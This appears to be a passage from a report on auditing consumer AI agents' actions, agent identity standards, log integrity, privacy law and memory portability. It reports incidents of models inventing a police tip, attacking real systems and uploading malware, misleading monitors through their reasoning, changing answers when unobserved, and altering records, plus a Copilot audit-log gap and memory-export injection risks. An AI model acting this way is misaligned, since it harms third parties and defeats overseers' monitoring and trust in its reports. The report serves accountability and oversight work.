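| What was it based on? | The emails, web pages and memories in the model's context | The agent provider, or the user's device if the agent runs there |
| Why did the agent choose it? | The model's written reasoning, and tests that re-run the model | The agent provider, in part |

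Sometimes another company runs the connector. It can see each tool call and the result, but not the conversation that led to the call.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the program around the model as a natural place to keep a log, because the agent's actions pass through it. In most consumer products, the agent provider runs that program. The provider is therefore often both the company best able to explain a mistake and the one that may be held responsible for it.

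### A reminder for an invoice already paid

Suppose a self-employed designer has connected an agent to a mailbox and an online bookkeeping service. At 6:10 on a Tuesday morning, a client receives an email from the designer's address requesting €2,400 for invoice 118 and mentioning a late fee. The client is annoyed, having paid on Friday. The designer does not remember writing the email.

The agent may have misread the invoice or followed an automation that the designer had forgotten. The bookkeeping service may have been out of date. An assistant who shares the mailbox may have written the email by hand, or a thief may have used a stolen token. Each explanation calls for a different response.

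| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The email and its technical headers | Whether a person or an agent wrote it |
| Mail service | The account, the time, the text and the app that sent it | What the designer asked for, or what the agent had read |
| Bookkeeping service | That the app opened invoice 118 at 6:09 | What the agent did with the information |
| Agent provider | The instructions, the text the agent read and its tool calls, if the provider kept them | Whether the client had really paid |
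| Designer | The sent email and the agent's activity list | The other parties' internal logs |

The designer starts with the sent folder, where the reminder looks like any other email. If the agent sent it through Gmail's programming interface, a hidden header line often shows that, but few people would know to look for it. The account settings list the apps with access to the mailbox, but not the messages each app sent.

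An agent's activity list may show "Sent 3 payment reminders" at 6:10. To check that entry, someone has to compare it with the mail service's log. If the mail service and the agent provider use unrelated reference numbers, they have to match the two logs by time, which is easy for three emails but much harder when an agent sends hundreds a day.

When the agent opened the invoice at 6:09, the bookkeeping service still listed it as overdue because the bank's data had not arrived. The data came in at 9:00, and the service updated the invoice to show that it had been paid on Friday. Anyone who looks at the invoice now will think the agent ignored a clear "paid" label. Unless the agent provider kept the text that the agent read, or the bookkeeping service keeps old versions of the invoice, the designer may get rid of the agent and leave the slow bank connection in place.

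### Where the evidence goes missing

Many services log an agent's actions as the user's own. A token normally identifies an account and an app, and the app may be the same for every agent the provider runs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OAuth and similar standards assume "a single authenticated principal", meaning one known person or machine behind each request. However, an agent's request can have several parties behind it.

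A shared token makes it even harder to tell who was behind an agent's action. If a team's bot uses one connection to a mailbox for everybody, the mail service's log shows the name of the person who set up the connection, even when a colleague asked for the email. If a thief used a copy of the token, the log entries would look much the same, except perhaps for an unfamiliar network address.

Screen automation leaves even fewer traces. An agent using a browser where the user is signed in sends the website the same kinds of request as a person clicking. A cloud agent may stand out because it connects from a data centre, but an agent on the user's laptop has the same IP address as the user and often uses the same browser. The legal question of whether an agent's clicks count as the user's has reached a US appeals court in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

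The agent's inputs can change or disappear, as the invoice did. Web pages, shared documents and prices change all the time, and some skills download new instructions from a server. The agent's own context also changes. After compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait, a copy of the final context would have contained no evidence that she gave it.

Logs may be deleted before anyone discovers a mistake. Microsoft sells its business customers audit logs for other companies' AI applications and keeps those logs for 180 days. EU payment rules give customers up to 13 months to report a payment they did not authorise, so a log could be deleted well before that deadline.

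Sub-agents add another gap in the record. If a coordinating agent asks a specialist to send the reminder, the specialist's log may contain only the coordinator's request. In the attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues staged through three agents, the last agent's log, read on its own, would have shown the attacker's words as the user's command.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Workplace software usually keeps much fuller logs than consumer products. Microsoft automatically records people's interactions with Copilot for organisations that have auditing turned on. Investigators use such logs to find out, for example, whether an employee copied confidential files before joining a competitor.

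On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that this log was unreliable. When an employee asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had opened the file on that person's behalf. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that the log was empty if the employee also asked Copilot not to include a link to the file. Triggering the flaw took no technical skill, and Korman found it by accident while testing a product that relied on the log.

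The behaviour suggests that the log entry depended on the link in Copilot's answer rather than on the opening of the file. If so, Microsoft put the logging in the wrong place. If a program logs each file when opening it, the wording of the model's reply doesn't affect the record.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it by mid-August. It did not give the flaw a public reference number, and on 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. One reason it gave was that customers had nothing to install. That is reasonable for logs created after the fix, but the fix could not restore entries that were already missing. Customers who didn't know about the flaw might take an empty log as proof that nobody had opened a file. Pistachio adds that some health organisations rely on these logs to meet legal requirements.

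*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from the specialist site Office 365 IT Pros, also describes the gap and the repair. The number of missing entries is unknown. Pistachio inferred from how easily the fault occurred that any organisation using Copilot probably had an incomplete log. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier, so it may have lasted a long time.

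### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An entry was missing in Copilot's case. In Philadelphia, two organisations each had a record, but for more than two months neither noticed what its own record contained.

The incident happened in one of Anthropic's own automated tests. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips, on a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", though the page contained no description.

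The model had been told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The list of banned actions did not cover inventing a witness in a murder case, though a person would probably have understood that this was not allowed.

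| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date the police learned of it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

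Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude left the name and contact fields blank on a tip to the police, so they had the text and the date but nothing that identified the sender. The rest of the evidence was in Anthropic's logs. If the tip had reached a detective, the police would have had no obvious way to learn that a model had written it, and they might have spent time looking for the witness.

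Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that this and similar incidents had minimal real-world effects. That seems fair for the tip, though largely because of a spam filter. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Few users have anything like Anthropic's logs, staff or tools. If the company took 72 days to notice the tip, a person whose agent fills in forms overnight may never notice a similar mistake. Ordinary users have one advantage because they asked for the task and may be waiting for the result, whereas nobody was waiting for the result of a test on a random page. That helps them notice problems only with the task itself, and a user who receives the right result has little reason to look for extra steps.

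Incidents can be hard to find in a large set of records. Earlier in 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but the search missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Households can't run searches like these, so a useful consumer record has to flag unusual actions for the user.

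### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The easiest way to investigate what an agent did is to ask it. An agent with a log in its context can often summarise the log correctly. But when a user asks why the agent did something, the model generates a plausible explanation from the text in its context, without reliable access to the computation that produced the action. A fluent explanation may therefore still be wrong.

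Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This is better evidence because it is written before anyone complains, but it can leave out what influenced the model's action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, and picking out the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is unlike managing someone's mailbox, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

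In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet it was using as a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the internet was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied solely on the model's own statements.

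Its researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the items to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. It was able to recognise the evidence, but the long task had apparently biased its interpretation.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It admitted that it might be 13% of the time in an ordinary conversation and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and was asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly lying, but an investigator would have received different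 answers depending on how and when they asked.

These were attacks under test conditions, without the safeguards in released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the wording affected the answers, which is a good reason for caution about any agent's account of itself. The model's reasoning can also mislead other software. Monitors designed to detect reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated.

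A better way to investigate causes is to change one thing and run the model again, because the result does not depend on the model's explanation. Anthropic did this by varying the position of a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time. The difference suggests that the model's recent activity affected whether it stopped.

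The designer's agent provider could run a similar test by changing invoice 118 to "paid" and seeing whether the agent still sends the reminder. If it doesn't, the outdated entry was probably the cause. The test requires the original context and the same version of the model, both of which the provider may have deleted. Anthropic also warns that edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

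An agent should not write the only record of its actions. In experiments by Anthropic, agents altered records and mislabelled a transcript. The program that runs the model should create the log, and the model should not have permission to change it.

### Giving the agent its own identity

If the designer's agent had its own identity, as agents do in Block's Buzz workspace, the mail service's entry for the reminder could read "invoice agent, for the designer". Microsoft's Entra Agent ID also gives agents their own entries in the directory where a company manages its employees' accounts.

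A standard way to record the relationship between user and agent has existed since 2020. RFC 8693, an extension to OAuth, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that makes it look like the user. Under delegation, the token identifies the user and, in a field called "act" (short for actor), the agent that is acting for the user. These fields can be nested when one agent passes work to another:

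```
{
  "sub": "designer@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinating-agent" }
  }
}
```

In this token, "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" field identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that gave it the work. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The designer grants access to the coordinating agent.
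2. The coordinating agent passes the task to the invoice agent.
3. The invoice agent presents its own credential and the delegated token to an authorisation server and asks for a new token.
4. The server checks that the invoice agent may act for the designer and issues a token with both agents' names.
5. The mail service checks the new token and copies the names into its log.

The method works only if the authorisation server supports it and the mail service saves the names. The standard tells services to base access decisions on the user and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents in the chain as information only, so a service can't use the inner field to block work that came through an untrusted agent. The token shows that the designer delegated access to the mailbox and helps establish who acted. It doesn't show whether the designer wanted this reminder, what the agent had read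 or why it acted.

Websites without connectors could identify agents through a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. The agent adds a digital signature to its requests, and the website checks the signature against a key that the agent's provider has published. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. If Anthropic's test agent had signed its requests and the police website had logged the signature, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic. The signature would normally identify the company but not the user.

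*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) makes the broader suggestion that agents carry identifiers, which could be linked to information such as who developed the agent, and that companies combine these with monitoring and activity logs. If each running copy of an agent had its own identifier, someone harmed by an agent could report exactly which copy was responsible. But people who run open-source agents on their own machines could remove the identifier, and a thief could copy an unsigned one.

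In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked in a concept paper how organisations should identify agents, limit what they may do, keep reliable logs and connect an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The centre considered existing standards such as OAuth and MCP instead of proposing a new system. The paper focuses on agents inside organisations, where an administrator can issue identities and require software to use them. A person with accounts at six unrelated companies has no such administrator. Private companies can also generally choose whether to follow NIST's guidance.

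### Signed records and provenance

An identity is of little use in a log that someone can quietly change. One protection is to link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the text produces a different fingerprint. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before:

fingerprint *n* = hash(entry *n* + fingerprint *n* − 1)

If someone deletes the 6:10 entry from the designer's log, every later fingerprint will fail to match. The agent provider could still hide the deletion by rebuilding the whole chain, so it should regularly sign the latest fingerprint and send it to the user or another company. If the provider later changed an earlier entry, the rebuilt chain would not match that copy.

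A signature can't show that an entry was true or complete when the provider created it. Copilot's log would have had the same gaps if it had been signed. Comparing logs from different organisations is a better check for omissions. For example, the mail service might have a message from an agent that is missing from the agent provider's log. To make this comparison possible, the agent's software could give each task a reference number and send it with every tool call, and the services could store it.

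Execution provenance goes further by recording how each result came from earlier data and steps. PROV, a web standard from 2013, provides a vocabulary for describing data, the activities that used or produced it, and the people or programs responsible, including who acted on whose behalf. In the designer's case, a provenance record would link the reminder to the tool call, the version of the invoice the agent read at 6:09, the automation that started the task, and the designer who created it.

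It is hard to trace an agent's output to its sources because anything in the model's context could have influenced what it wrote. An accurate record may therefore have to list 50 emails as possible sources for one sentence. The labels that CaMeL and GAAP attach to data would make the record more precise, showing, for example, that an amount came from invoice 118 and an address from the client list, but those systems are slower and less flexible.

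### What an adequate record contains

A record good enough to settle the designer's complaint would need about ten fields.

| Field | Entry for the payment reminder |
|---|---|
| Time and task number | Tuesday 6:10, with the number sent to every service involved |
| Action | Send email, with the exact text and recipient |
| Result | Accepted, with the mail service's own message number |
| Agent | Provider, agent, version of the software and model |
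| Chain of delegation | Designer, coordinating agent, invoice agent |
| Permission | The grant that the agent used and its scope, but not the token itself |
| Instruction | "Chase overdue invoices every Tuesday", created in March |
| Approval | None for this email; the designer approved the automation in March |
| Inputs | Invoice 118 as it stood at 6:09, the client list and any memories used |
| Stated reason | "Invoice 118 is overdue", labelled as text from the model |

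If the user approved an action, the record should also include what the approval prompt displayed, since the prompt may have left out the text or the recipients.

The record should also include blocked and failed actions. In the dinner example, a log of only successful bookings would omit the first restaurant, which still has Ana's medical details. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that agents may eventually produce records of their inputs, rationale and approvals. The rationale is the least reliable of these and should never replace the inputs.

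Few people want to read ten fields for each of 40 daily actions. Agent providers could show a short list by default, with messages to new recipients, payments and failed attempts at the top, and let users open an entry for the details. They should also let users export the record in a standard format, since someone in a dispute with the provider may need an accountant or lawyer to examine it.

### When the record becomes a surveillance risk

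A record this detailed would create a privacy problem because it would put extracts from email, bank data and medical messages in one place, along with notes on what the user was trying to do. It would be valuable to thieves, and possibly to an employer or a divorcing spouse.

Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that letting administrators read fuller Copilot data in a general audit log would be a major violation of privacy, and that an attacker who took over one administrator's account could harvest large amounts of sensitive information. Splunk sells software for analysing logs, so it has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate these risks.

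Courts can also order companies to keep records that users expected to disappear. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others. The order affected people who had nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until that September. A similar order covering an agent's records would preserve more than the user's side of a conversation.

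An agent's log would also include other people, like Ana. Talebirad and colleagues warn of a similar problem with glasses and microphones that record continuously and capture bystanders. They also argue that much depends on who controls the data. The same detailed history could help a person keep to their goals, or help a platform target them with advertising when they drift from those goals.

People seem to want more help removing old data than preserving it. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) showed 116 people in the United States storyboards of nine AI agents for managing privacy. The three most popular dealt with information that people had already shared. One of these would check in as a person's preferences changed and adjust old data to match. The participants were judging ideas about phone apps, not agents' logs, so their answers don't settle how long a log should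 be kept. An agent also can't clean up old disclosures without some record of where the information went.

The objection applies strongly to keeping everything in one place for years, but much less to keeping a short list of actions. For each action, an agent provider could keep a record of what was done, when, by which agent, to which recipient and with what permission. It could keep this record for a year or more, but delete the full text of the inputs after a few weeks unless the user reports a problem. The user could keep an encrypted copy of the inputs for longer. If the provider has stored fingerprints of the inputs, the user can later prove that the copy matches the original.

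Even this arrangement has limits. A plain fingerprint of something short, such as a bank balance, is easy to reverse by trying every likely amount, so the software has to mix in a secret value first. The short list can also reveal private information, such as weekly messages to a cancer clinic. Once the provider deletes the full context, nobody can re-run the model to look for a cause unless the user kept a copy. It makes sense to keep the context longer for payments, where disputes can begin months later, than for searches and calendar lookups.

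The identifiers that make agents traceable carry a similar risk. If an agent used the same identifier on every website, companies could combine their logs to follow its user around the internet. Using a different identifier for each service, with only the agent provider able to link them, would prevent most of this tracking, but the provider could still follow the user across all of them.

### What the law requires

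Few laws yet require anyone to keep a detailed log of a consumer agent's actions. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs, generally for at least six months. But "high-risk" refers to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so an agent that books dinners or sends invoices will usually not count as high-risk. The Act's duties on those who use AI systems also do not apply to people using them for personal purposes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

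Another part of the Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Companies must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This could help the designer's client if an emailed reminder counts as direct interaction, but the rule requires only a notice, not a log of what the agent did.

European data protection law gives people a right to see the personal data that a company holds about them. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice decided that this right can cover the dates and purposes of searches in a customer's data, though not usually the names of the employees who made them. A user could request an agent's log from its provider under this right, and Ana could ask for entries about her. But the right covers only what the company has kept, so if it deleted the inputs after a week, a request in the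 second week may produce very little.

Payments have stronger protection. Under EU rules, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the payment company must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. A record that someone used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove authorisation. US rules also place the burden of proof on the bank, but they generally treat a transfer as authorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. It is unclear how this applies to software acting on a customer's instructions. Neither set of rules helps with a false payment reminder, because no money has moved.

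California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip to the police that ends up in a spam folder would probably not qualify.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may have a wider effect on consumer agents. From 11 December 2027, it will require many software products sold in the EU to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, where the product's risks warrant it. The Act covers apps that people install and the remote processing those apps depend on, but generally not website-only services or open-source software that nobody sells. The records are meant for security, so a product could comply without recording why an agent sent an email. Users will also have the right to turn the recording off.

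## What makes an agent hard to leave

After the trouble over invoice 118, the designer may want to try another agent. The emails and invoices would stay with the mail and bookkeeping services, so switching would not put them at risk. But the old agent has months of notes about clients, a list of working automations and permission to use every connected account, and a competitor would start without any of these.

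Users are locked in when the losses from leaving a product outweigh the benefits of a better alternative. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier predicted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025) that memory would lock in chatbot users. The more a company learns about someone, the better it can serve them, and the less likely they are to leave for a competitor with better quality or privacy. An agent adds several other reasons to stay.

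### The parts of lock-in

| Part | Can the user export it? | Could a rival agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Partly, usually as text | Yes, but it may interpret the text differently |
| Corrected habits | Only those the agent wrote down | Partly, since another model may follow the same instruction differently |
| Grants and stored credentials | Not the grants; passwords sometimes | No, the user has to connect each account again |
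| Standing automations | Often only by copying the wording | Yes, after someone rebuilds and tests them |
| Add-ons | Text-based skills, usually | Yes, if it has the tools that the skill needs |
| Bundling with an office suite or phone | There is nothing to export | It needs its own access and often its own subscription |

The habits an agent has learned from a user's corrections are the hardest part of lock-in to see. Over a few months, the designer might tell the agent to make reminders friendlier, to ignore unpaid amounts under €50 and to treat "the Lisbon job" as one particular client. The agent may save some of these corrections as memories, while others exist only in old conversations that it can search. The designer has also learned how to word requests for this agent, and some of that skill will be useless with another.

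Access grants should not be transferable between agent providers. A mail service issues its tokens to one provider's app, and if that provider passed them to a competitor, it would be giving away access that the user had approved only for the first provider. Reconnecting the accounts takes time, but it gives the user a chance to choose narrower permissions or leave an account out.

The instruction "chase overdue invoices every Tuesday" is easy to copy to a new agent, but the working automation also includes a schedule, two connectors, a list of clients to leave alone and permission to send without asking. *What should survive when you change AI tools* (2026), a personal blog post, lists such authority rules among the things that should move, along with the state of current projects, reusable methods, coordination and evidence. Losing an authority rule could be worse than losing a preference.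 If "never write to the tax office without asking" isn't transferred, the new agent starts with fewer limits than the old one.

Leaving also requires some work on the old agent. Unless the designer turns off its automations, both agents may send the same client a reminder. The designer should also save the action record before closing the account, in case a client complains later, and then revoke the old grants.

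### An illustrative switching cost

Suppose a user with 14 connected accounts and 20 automations switches to a new agent. Reconnecting each account takes 5 minutes, and rebuilding each automation takes 15. For the first 13 weeks, the new agent needs 10 more corrections a week than the old one did, and each correction takes 2 minutes.

| Task | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect accounts | 14 × 5 | 70 |
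| Rebuild automations | 20 × 15 | 300 |
| Make extra corrections | 13 × 10 × 2 | 260 |
| Total | 70 + 300 + 260 | 630 |

If the new agent saves the user 15 minutes a month, the user recovers the 630 minutes spent on switching after 42 months (630 ÷ 15). If moving the automations took no work, switching would take only 330 minutes, and the user would recover that time after 22 months.

A user who expects to keep the new agent for two years would gain 24 × 15 = 360 minutes from it. Switching takes 630 minutes, so this user is locked in. Portable automations would cut that to 330 minutes, which is enough to make switching worthwhile. Portable connections alone would not be enough, because reconnecting accounts, though the first chore a new user meets, accounts for only 11% of the total.

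These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much better the new agent is. If it saved an hour a month, the user would recover the time spent switching in under 11 months. The new agent could also recreate the automations from a written list. If the user spent 3 minutes checking each one, the total switching time would fall to 390 minutes, which the user would recover in 26 months at a saving of 15 minutes a month. The calculation leaves out mistakes during the move, such as a missed rent payment, and the effort of finding out whether the new agent is better.

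### Memory export and import in 2026

*Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) dates the introduction of memory to February 2024 for ChatGPT, February 2025 for Google's Gemini and September 2025 for Anthropic's Claude. Tools for moving memory between products followed in 2026. Google launched its import feature on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026), and Anthropic was already offering one earlier that month.

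| Product | Bringing information in | Taking information out | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Paste a list of memories | Copy the memory text | Import is experimental and may drop personal details |
| Gemini | Paste a list of memories or upload old chats | Download chats through Google's Takeout service | No import of project files; some accounts and regions excluded |
| ChatGPT | No import tool in OpenAI's October guide to memory | Download chats or copy the memory summary | The summary is incomplete |
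| OpenClaw | Copy files onto the machine | Copy files from the machine | Other agents may organise memory differently |

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a simple way to move memories from another chatbot. The user gives the old chatbot a prepared request to list everything it has stored about them, then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the facts and saves them as separate memories. Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may not keep details about the user's family or hobbies. Anthropic also warns that the import may not always work.

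Gemini accepts a pasted list too. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* adds that users can upload their chat history and continue old conversations. They can upload up to five compressed files a day, each up to 5 GB. The feature is for adults with personal accounts. In April it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* has since announced it for British users. Google says users still have to move project files by hand. A user who imports a long chat history gives a second company much more information than a list of preferences would, and Google may use the imported chats to train its models.

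Both methods depend on how completely the old chatbot answers. The prepared request includes an instruction to confirm that nothing is missing, but a model's confirmation is weak evidence that its answer is complete. With ChatGPT, for example, a full list may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product can draw on saved memories, past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the summary users can read leaves some of this out. A fact that ChatGPT would have looked up in an old email may not appear in any list of memories.

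A new agent can also misread the old agent's notes. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, imagine an agent that has noted that its user prefers emails that get quickly to the point. Another agent might take this to mean that the user doesn't care about politeness. They suggest that the old agent could instead brief the new one in a long conversation, answering thousands of questions about what its notes mean. This might preserve more of the context, but it could also reveal an employer's secrets, and a provider could train its agent to explain its notes badly.

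Easy export also creates a security risk. A user may have good reason to ask an agent to list every memory, but a thief could put the same request in an email the agent reads. A separate export page that requires the user to sign in again is safer than relying on the model to identify who is asking. Importing memories is risky too. If an attacker has planted a false memory in the old agent, the user may paste it into the new one with the rest, probably without any record of where it came from.

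### Why MCP moves connectors but not memory

MCP makes one part of switching easier because many agents can use the same connector. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that promotes moving personal data between services, built an MCP server for its library of data formats. Its *Expanding AI capabilities for everyone with the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that one integration works with most popular chat apps. A user who switches to another compatible agent will therefore often find the same services available, but must sign in to each one again.

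The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers only the exchange between an agent and a service. It does not define how the agent stores what it learns, turns a correction into a rule or decides when to start an automation. MCP lets memory and context move from one app to another, as New America writes, but only while a single agent is working. The agent's provider keeps the resulting memory, and a competitor that connects to the same apps does not receive it.

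Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues, of the software company MacPaw, have proposed a format to fill this gap. Their Portable Memory is a folder of plain files containing dated events, facts, procedures and a short profile for the agent to use in every conversation. If the importing program doesn't recognise a type of record, it must keep the record unchanged so that it isn't lost when the user moves again. The folder can note that a password exists but never contains the password. It also lists deletions, which the importing program applies before it adds anything, so an old copy can't bring back a memory the user has erased.

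The format works in two programs and one product, all made by MacPaw. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues say wider adoption is unproven. They also describe two other proposals with similar aims, so users may end up with several competing standards. Even a successful standard would transfer only the habits the old agent had written down. Frazier and Joseph add that governments could standardise agent memory too early and freeze designs that are still changing.

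People can copy their whole mailbox to a new email provider, including which messages they have read, using a long-established standard called IMAP. Lisa Dusseault of the Data Transfer Initiative has used it to change providers twice. But there was agreement on what an email message and a folder were long before most people needed to move them, and there is no such agreement on what an agent's memory is.

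### What the right to data portability covers

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to receive personal data they have "provided" to a company, in a format that software can read, and to pass it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them, which will usually be true of a consumer agent.

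The important word is "provided". The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), from the group that then represented Europe's privacy regulators, interpret it broadly. It covers what users enter and what a service observes them doing, such as their searches or heartbeat readings. It does not cover what the company infers from that data, including the results of personalisation. The designer's agent might have all of these:

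| What the agent has | Origin | Within Article 20? |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't call clients before ten" | The designer typed it | Yes |
| A log of when the designer approves emails | The agent observed it | Yes |
| "Gets anxious about money near the end of the month" | The agent inferred it | No |
| "Prefers short emails", after the designer shortened several drafts | The agent inferred it from observed edits | The edits yes, the conclusion probably not |

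Article 20 therefore covers much of the raw data but usually not the conclusions drawn from it that make an agent feel familiar. This distinction is hard to apply to agents, which often rewrite something the user said as a short memory. Excluding a memory that merely restates the user's words would make little sense. The guidelines predate such products, and they are regulators' advice, which a court could reject.

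The Working Party says explicitly that a different part of the GDPR, the right of access, can still let people see inferences about them. This may narrow the gap more than it once would have, because a new agent can read an ordinary document without a special format. California's privacy law also counts inferences as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can generally ask to see them. Providers may object that their inferences are proprietary. Under the European guidelines, they can withhold some information to protect a trade secret, but they can't refuse the whole request for that reason.

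Article 20 has practical limits too:

- A company normally has a month to respond and can take up to three for a complex request.
- It doesn't have to keep data longer than usual in case someone later wants to move it.
- It must send the data directly to another company only if this is technically feasible.
- The new provider doesn't have to accept the data.
- Moving the data doesn't delete the old copy, so the user has to request that separately.

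The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that direct transfers remain rare and questions whether technical difficulty still excuses this. Trust may be a larger obstacle. A provider that sends a full personal history to an unknown company could be helping a fraudster, so the initiative checks receiving companies through a registry. The initiative's own principles, in *AI & Data Portability*, go further than the guidelines by including all personal data used to customise an AI service.

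Other people's data moves with the user's. The Working Party accepts that people may take records that mention others, such as their emails and contacts, but the new company may not use that information for its own purposes, such as advertising to those people. A record of Ana's nut allergy could therefore reach a second agent provider, which could use it to help the user book dinner but not to advertise nut-free biscuits to Ana.

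Large platforms may have broader duties. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the companies it designates as gatekeepers to give users continuous and real-time access to the data they provide or generate on covered services. This can help someone leave an agent only if the agent is part of a covered service. Draft guidelines announced at the *109th Plenary meeting* of the EDPB, the body that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, address portability under both the act and the GDPR. In May, Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

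### OpenClaw's local gateway

Developers often use the word "harness" for the program around an agent's model. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) points out that the user's data is in the harness. The big companies supply the model and the harness as one product, so a user who wants a different model has to leave the data behind or find a way to export it.

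*OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes how OpenClaw keeps an agent's connections and memory separate from the model. A program called the Gateway runs on the user's machine and manages the connections and the memory files, which people can read and edit. For each task, it sends the relevant information to the chosen model. Users can switch from Claude to ChatGPT or to an open model such as DeepSeek with a one-line command, without moving the connections or memory.

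In the illustrative example, this would remove the 370 minutes spent on connections and automations. Some of the 260 minutes of corrections would remain, because a new model may interpret the same notes differently or need more explicit instructions. Even if all 260 minutes remained, the payback period would fall from 42 months to about 17. FitzGerald concludes that lock-in is "a design choice, not a technical reality", and the evidence supports this for changing models.

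A company that runs the whole agent can update it, back up its memory and respond to attacks. With OpenClaw, the user takes on much of this work in exchange, and the product's security record shows that many people do it badly. If maintenance takes 30 minutes a month, after 21 months the user will have spent the 630 minutes that switching would have taken. People who enjoy running their own software may not mind, but for most users it would not be worth the time.

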